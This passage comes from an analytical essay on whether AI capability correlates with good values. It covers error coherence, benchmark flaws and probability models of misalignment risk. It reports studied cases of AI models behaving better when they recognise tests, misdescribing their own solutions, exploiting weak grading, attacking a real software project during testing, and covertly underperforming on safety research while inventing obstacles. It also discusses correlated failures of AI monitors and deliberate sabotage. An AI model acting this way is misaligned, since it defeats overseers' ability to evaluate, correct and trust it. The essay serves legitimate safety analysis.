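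Barak's optimism also assumes that models are not scheming. He had seen little sign of models scheming or colluding, which allows developers to use some models to monitor others, and he called this perhaps the best news in AI safety. He warned that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

### Whether failures become more coherent

A capable AI with a bad final goal should fail in a consistent direction, since it keeps pursuing the same thing. An AI that is merely unreliable should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which description fits today's models better by dividing their errors into two parts:

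error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4, but only the first model's errors are systematic. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

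In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming and safety questionnaires, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more coherent and sometimes less so.

Incoherence can rise without a model becoming more erratic. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 0.2. A larger model with 1 of each has an incoherence of 0.5, although it has half the variance and much less total error. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a simple optimization procedure. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

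The results count somewhat against the idea that today's failures come from a single hidden goal that capable models pursue more and more consistently. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. They also think their findings make reward hacking relatively more important, because a model can still learn a bad goal that its training rewarded. But they could measure bias only where they knew the right answer, and their method can't show whether a model has a stable goal that it pursues only when it gets the chance. All the leading models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

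### Safety tests that measure something else

Some tests of good behavior mostly measure knowledge. In 2024, *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, showed that apparent progress on safety can partly reflect progress in general capability. A developer could then train a more knowledgeable model and announce it as a safer one. A correlation between capability and scores on such tests is weak evidence about values, because the scores partly measure capability.

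R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, has this problem. In this test, models read records of what AI agents did and classify each record as safe or unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores. But the share of safe records that they called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Researchers could therefore use the same answers to report either a strong link between capability and judgment or almost none, depending on which measure they chose.

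R-Judge's official score also gives no direct credit for recognizing safe behavior, as Wang and colleagues point out. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

Incompetence distorts scores in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of 18 models, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. It was also the worst of the 18 at recognizing safe records on R-Judge, because it called nearly everything unsafe. Its high AgentHarm score could come from refusals or from failed attempts, and only refusals would be evidence about its values.

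### Models that recognize tests

Claude Fable 5.2, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an artificial situation that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, and sometimes added a line saying the environment was part of a behavioral benchmark.

| | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
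|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one without the extra line and 46 points less often with it, so the line doubled the apparent improvement. Some of the improvement seems real, unless Fable 5.2 sometimes guessed that it was in a test without any hint. peralice did this work in a few days, compared the models in a single environment, and calls the results very tentative.

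Fable 5.2 also seemed almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other tests, cheating about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. In the remaining cases, which peralice first suspected were false accusations by the graders, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions in ways that mattered. It seemed to lie, exaggerate and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and differed mainly in avoiding recognizable traps. On Gray Swan's test, too, both models cheated 4.1 percent of the time.

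A model that recognizes a test may follow the rules strictly because it has learned that this is the right way to behave in a test, much as a driver does during a driving exam. It isn't necessarily hiding bad values, but an evaluator wants to know how it will behave the rest of the time. If more capable models recognize more tests, capability will correlate more positively with measured conduct than with everyday conduct.

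A model could also behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere because it believes the scenario is fictional. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test in which the researchers had deliberately given models internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were unsure how far the model believed the scenario was fictional. If it thought no real person was involved, the attack would be weaker evidence of bad values, though it would still show dangerous carelessness.

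AISI tried to settle this by replaying the scenario, and reported the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, unless the model didn't believe what it was told. It also illustrates the gap between knowing what is right and acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement could come from better values, better test recognition or both.

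### When a model holds back

Capability scores can be misleading too. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when the work was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

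The newer model behaved worse here, in a way that tests of cheating would not detect and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows that a new kind of misconduct can appear while older kinds become rarer, in which case an average of existing tests would show only the improvement.

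The finding's implications for GPT-6 Astra's values are harder to judge. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. Someone who wants AI to have scruples might welcome the doubts and object only to the concealment, while someone who mainly wants AI to follow instructions would object to both.

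Deliberate underperformance also makes the correlation harder to measure. Researchers who plot values against capability usually assume that a low capability score means low ability. But if a model does badly on purpose at tasks that conflict with its values, its values affect both scores. A very capable model could then look mediocre, and researchers couldn't correct the error without knowing which tasks conflicted with its values.

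METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, faced these limits when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In October METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If risk is low because capabilities are limited, it will not stay low as models become more capable, even if their measured behavior keeps improving.

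## How a correlation would change the probability of misalignment

A positive correlation between capability and good values would make a highly capable AI less likely to be misaligned than one of average capability. A simple model can show roughly how much less likely. Its results are illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has a single scale for measuring an AI's values.

### A simple model

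In a simple model, each agent in a reference population has a capability score C and a value score V, where a higher V means better values. Both scores have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. An agent with a capability score of 3 is three standard deviations above average, and about one agent in 740 scores higher. An agent counts as misaligned if its value score is below a required standard, t.

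Among agents with capability c, the average value score is rc and the standard deviation is √(1 − r²). The probability that one of them is misaligned is therefore

P(misaligned | C = c) = Φ((t − rc)/√(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If r is 0.3, for example, agents with a capability score of 3 have an average value score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.95. A standard of 0 is 0.94 standard deviations below their average, so 17 percent of them fall short of it. The table gives the risk for agents with a capability score of 3.

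| Correlation (r) | Misaligned if t = 0 | Misaligned if t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 72% |

Half of the population meets a standard of 0. At this standard, a correlation of 0.3 cuts very capable agents' risk of misalignment by about two thirds, even though it accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in values. An agent of average capability still has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned.

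Only about 2 percent of the population meets a standard of 2. With a correlation of 0.3, a very capable agent is more than five times as likely to meet it, but still has an 88 percent chance of being misaligned. Raising the standard from 0 to 2 changes the risk more than switching between any two correlations in the table.

Two people could therefore agree about the correlation and disagree completely about the risk, because they disagree about how good an AI's values must be for it to be safe. Someone who thinks a small error in a powerful AI's values would be disastrous will set a high standard. Thorstad, who imagines an AI that cares slightly too much about green tea, would accept a lower one. An AI that reliably let people correct it might also be safe enough with fairly mediocre values.

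A correlation could also be negative. Wang and colleagues reported correlations with capability of −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. With a standard of 0, the first would give very capable agents a 69 percent risk of misalignment, and the second would give them a 14 percent risk. Neither test measures an AI's values as a whole, so the choice of what to measure could matter as much as any trend in the results.

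### A standard that rises with capability

More capable systems probably need better values. A chatbot that slightly prefers pleasing people to telling the truth may give some bad advice. The same preference could be much more dangerous in a system that manages a company's security and reports on its own work.

Developers' rules already become stricter as capability rises. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models. The company wants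 this documentation to become the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though it expects this rigor to be harder to achieve for AI. These rules cover safeguards more than values, but they reflect the same idea that reducing risk enough for one model may not be enough for the next.

The simple model can include this by letting the standard t rise by half a point for every point of capability c, so that t = 0.5c.

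| Correlation (r) | Misaligned at c = 3 | Misaligned at c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the average value score doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 as capability rises from 3 to 6. But the standard rises from 1.5 to 3, so the risk of falling short of it grows from about 74 to 90 percent, even though more capable agents have better values on average. The risk falls with capability only if the correlation is greater than 0.5, the rate at which the standard rises.

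This resembles Boaz Barak's view that alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes. In his post on Windows on Theory, he says the main aim of his technical research is to increase the slope of the "alignment line". In the model, that slope is r.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a real system, Claude Mythos Preview. Although the company considered it better aligned than any of its earlier models, it judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much more capable, particularly at software engineering and hacking, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic expected a far more capable model with the same tendencies to be riskier still, and concluded that it had to speed up its work on reducing risk.

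The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes an analogy that Anthropic used to explain this. A careful, experienced mountain guide might put clients in greater danger than a careless beginner, because the experienced guide can take them up much more dangerous mountains. The analogy supports a rising standard but doesn't show how fast it rises. Anthropic's risk ratings are also judgments expressed in words rather than numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk compared with February.

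Better safeguards could slow the rise in the required standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in isolated environments during research, monitoring them closely inside the company and blocking some harmful actions. If such measures limited this rise to 0.2 points per point of capability, a correlation of 0.3 would be enough to lower the risk from 38 percent at a capability score of 3 to 26 percent at 6. Strong safeguards can therefore make up for a weak correlation, as long as a more capable model can't get around them.

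### Extrapolating beyond today's models

Even a capability score of 3 is outside most of the evidence. In a sample of 40 models, about as many as Wang and colleagues tested for blackmail and leaks, the most capable would typically score about 2.2. A score of 6 would occur less than once in 500 million, so a system with that score would be far outside the population that produced the correlation.

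The correlation between capability and values depends on how widely capability varies in the sample. Leading models released in the same year are all fairly capable, so differences in capability can explain little of the variation in their behavior, while other influences vary as much as they do among all models. A correlation of 0.5 across a broad population would fall to about 0.28 in a group whose capability varies half as much. A weak correlation among leading models is therefore compatible with a much stronger one across all models.

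An improvement in capability goes with the same improvement in values in both groups. The correlation is stronger in the broad population only because capability has a wider range there, so a correlation measured in one group needs to be adjusted for range before it is applied to the other. An analyst who applied the narrow group's 0.28 without adjustment to an agent three standard deviations above average in the broad population would calculate a risk of 19 percent, with a standard of 0. The correct figure is 4 percent.

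*Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 essay by Gregory Lewis, explains why the top scorer on one measure is usually not the top scorer on another that correlates with it. Height helps at basketball, but the tallest people are seldom the best players, because agility and coordination matter too. Few people are extremely tall, and most of them have ordinary agility. Many more are merely very tall, so some of them will also be exceptionally agile, and the best player will probably be one of these. For the same reason, the most capable AI will probably not be the one with the best values. A reader ran simulations and found that the correlation had to be above roughly 0.95 before the top scorer on one measure was more likely than not to be the top scorer on the other.

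Lewis calculates that people four standard deviations above average on one trait will average only two above on the other. (He gives this for an "R-square" of 0.5, but it is true of a correlation of 0.5, which has an R-square of 0.25.) At eight standard deviations, the expected score on the other trait would be four. If the traits are capability and good values, the gap between them grows from two standard deviations to four, even though the correlation is the same. That is dangerous if more capable agents need to meet a higher standard of values. If the standard is fixed, more capable agents are still more likely to meet it, just as Lewis would still bet on a player who is 6 feet 11 inches tall over one who is 6 feet 4.

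Extrapolation can fail more badly if the relationship changes. Taller children have larger vocabularies because both height and vocabulary increase with age, but we wouldn't expect basketball players to have the largest vocabularies. A correlation between capability and values that comes from a shared cause could break down in the same way. Soares's sharp left turn would also break the correlation.

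Anthropic extrapolates from its earlier models when it argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals. None of those models had shown signs of such goals, so Anthropic reasons that the way it makes models tends not to produce them. It gave this argument less weight than before because capability rose more from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. The trend also hasn't been perfectly steady, since Anthropic found in later tests of behavior that Claude Mythos 5 was "slightly behind Mythos Preview", though ahead of most earlier Claude models.

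The argument also assumes that people would notice dangerous goals. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an explanation of Anthropic's August risk report, says the most important claim in the company's case is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That claim becomes harder to rely on as models become more capable, which is also when an extrapolation depends on it most.

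One way to handle doubt about a trend is to average over the possibilities. If a correlation of 0.3 has a 40 percent chance of holding for very capable systems, and the correlation is otherwise zero, the risk with a standard of 0 is

0.4 × 17% + 0.6 × 50% ≈ 37%.

The estimated probability of misalignment would be 50 percent for someone who ignored the trend and 17 percent for someone who was sure of it. Doubt about the trend removes more than half of this reduction, but the remaining reduction is still useful.

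This assumes that if the trend failed, capability and values would be unrelated. The correlation might instead turn negative, for example if training for long tasks rewarded cheating. If the chances were 40 percent for a correlation of 0.3, 30 percent for zero and 30 percent for −0.3, the probability of misalignment would be about 47 percent, only slightly lower than the estimate that ignores the trend.

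### One premise among six

Misalignment is only one step in most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divided one such argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith compares the answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

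| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
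| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his total to about 5 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. The superforecasters estimated the total directly at 1 percent, about five times what their separate answers imply. Carlsmith warns that the number of premises can bias the result, and that people judging a later premise may struggle to imagine the earlier ones being true. His total is a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways.

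A correlation between capability and good values bears most directly on premise 3. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so if evidence of a correlation halved his figure for premise 3 from 40 to 20 percent, his total would also halve, from 5.1 to 2.6 percent. A smaller change might be easier to justify. The uncertain trend in the simple model reduced the risk from 50 to 37 percent, and the same proportional reduction would lower premise 3 to about 30 percent and the total to 3.8 percent. Applying that reduction to premise 3 is crude, because premise 3 is about how hard it is to build aligned agents, while the simple model is about how many agents are misaligned.

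Changes to other premises can easily outweigh such a change. The first two look much more likely now than in 2021, since companies already use highly capable models as autonomous agents. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the other four unchanged gives a total of 9.9 percent. Halving premise 3 then lowers the total to 4.9 percent, close to the original figure.

The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, but their overall probability was much lower because they doubted that misaligned AI would do enormous damage or take control. Even if they halved their probability for premise 3 because of a strong correlation, their overall probability would fall only from about 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Thorstad disputes that AI agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale. Someone who accepts his criticism could assign a low overall probability without believing in any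 correlation.

A correlation gives less reason to doubt premise 6 than it might seem to. Humanity's loss of control would be less terrible if AI had good values, and Carlsmith considers the possibility that highly intelligent systems will converge on similar goals. He credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that Bostrom's thesis leaves room for this. But premise 6 applies only after AI has taken power from nearly everyone against their will, which would be strong evidence that these particular systems did not have good values, whatever the average values of systems that capable.

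Misleading evidence of a correlation could raise the risk. If more capable models behave better only in tests, developers and customers will still trust them more and give them more access, which would make premise 3 or 4 more likely.

### Many systems and shared failures

A low risk for each system can still add up to a high risk across many systems. If 100 systems each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, each system's risk would have to be about one in 10,000.

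The 100 systems might instead be copies of one model. If that model has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes every copy fail in the same situation, the chance of at least one failure is only 1 percent, but then all 100 fail. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but whether they happen together matters greatly if people could cope with a few failures and not with many at once. If a disaster requires at least ten systems to fail together, its probability is less than one in ten million with independent failures and 1 percent with identical copies.

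Real AI systems are somewhere in between, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after adjusting for whether they came from the same company.

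Part of this pattern could come from the questions, since those that very accurate models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. But other tasks show similar agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

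A second model's opinion is less useful when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote among the 15 was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

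The same weakness could affect AI systems that monitor one another. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions will both miss 1 percent of them if their errors are independent, and 5.5 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

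These studies measured mistakes of knowledge and judgment, which may not follow the same pattern as bad values. Cheating rates differ widely between developers, so their models don't share every fault. But if greater capability makes models more alike, it could lower the average risk of failure while making it more likely that many systems fail together. A correlation coefficient for capability and values would reflect only the change in average risk.

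### Fewer failures, greater harm

An average failure rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Suppose an older model fails on 2 percent of important tasks, and each failure does $1 million of damage. Its successor fails on only 1 percent, but each failure does $10 million of damage because the model has more access and skill. The failure rate halves, but expected damage per task rises from $20,000 to $100,000. To keep expected damage constant, the successor would have to fail on only 0.2 percent of tasks.

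Heavier use makes this worse. If people gave the successor three times as many important tasks, total expected harm would be 15 times as high. A company could accurately report that its models were behaving better than ever even as their expected harm grew.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides expected harm by type of misalignment and separately assesses, for each type, whether the models have it, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave in some ways, so it assigns a high probability to known kinds of misalignment being present, but it expects little catastrophic harm from them. It is less confident that it could prevent harm from severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in nearly every situation, so there it relies mainly on the claim that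 such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

A correlation between capability and good values would mostly reduce the chance that a model is misaligned. But greater capability could also increase the damage a misaligned model can do and the chance that it evades safeguards. If the chance of misalignment fell by half and each of the other two factors doubled, expected harm would double.

### Building the unlikely combination on purpose

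Everything so far concerns accidental misalignment. Modal orthogonality matters most when someone wants to build a capable AI with bad goals. In the simple model, very capable agents have a 4 percent risk of misalignment if the correlation is 0.5 and the standard is 0, but this describes agents from one particular process. Someone who wanted bad goals would use a different process, and the 4 percent might not apply to it.

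Such a person doesn't have to want to hurt people in general. A government might want a capable AI that would help it crush its opponents, and a criminal might want one willing to commit fraud. Either could consider the AI perfectly aligned with their wishes, while everyone else would consider the AI's goals dangerous.

Researchers create misaligned models on purpose to study them. Anthropic reports that it has done this, but that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. This suggests that some combinations of capability and bad values take deliberate effort to produce. However, the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's much greater capability limits how far the findings apply to it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* recounts that, by August, a hacking incident involving the AI platform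 Hugging Face had made Anthropic less confident in its evidence from deliberately misaligned models.

Anthropic also thinks it unlikely that anyone will cause a catastrophe by secretly misaligning its models. It argues that a saboteur would struggle to insert a capable hidden flaw undetected, and would have little selfish reason to want a catastrophe. The post calls this reasoning unsatisfying, and the argument from self-interest seems weak, since saboteurs can misjudge the consequences or care about a cause more than themselves. The reasoning also offers little reassurance about other developers, who might openly build harmful goals into a model. Anyone could also retrain an open-weight model, and the work on emergent misalignment suggests that narrow fine-tuning might be enough to misalign it.

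The risk that someone deliberately builds a dangerous system limits how much safety a correlation can provide. If that risk is 5 percent and the separate risk of accidental misalignment is 4 percent, the chance of at least one is about 9 percent. Even a perfect correlation among ordinary models would leave the 5 percent unchanged.

Such a system might be hard to build, especially if strong orthogonality is false, and the difficulty would deter some people. Developers with more capable, well-aligned systems could also use them to detect a harmful one and defend against it. These defenses would help much less if attacking were far easier than defending, or if the people building the harmful system had the most capable AI.
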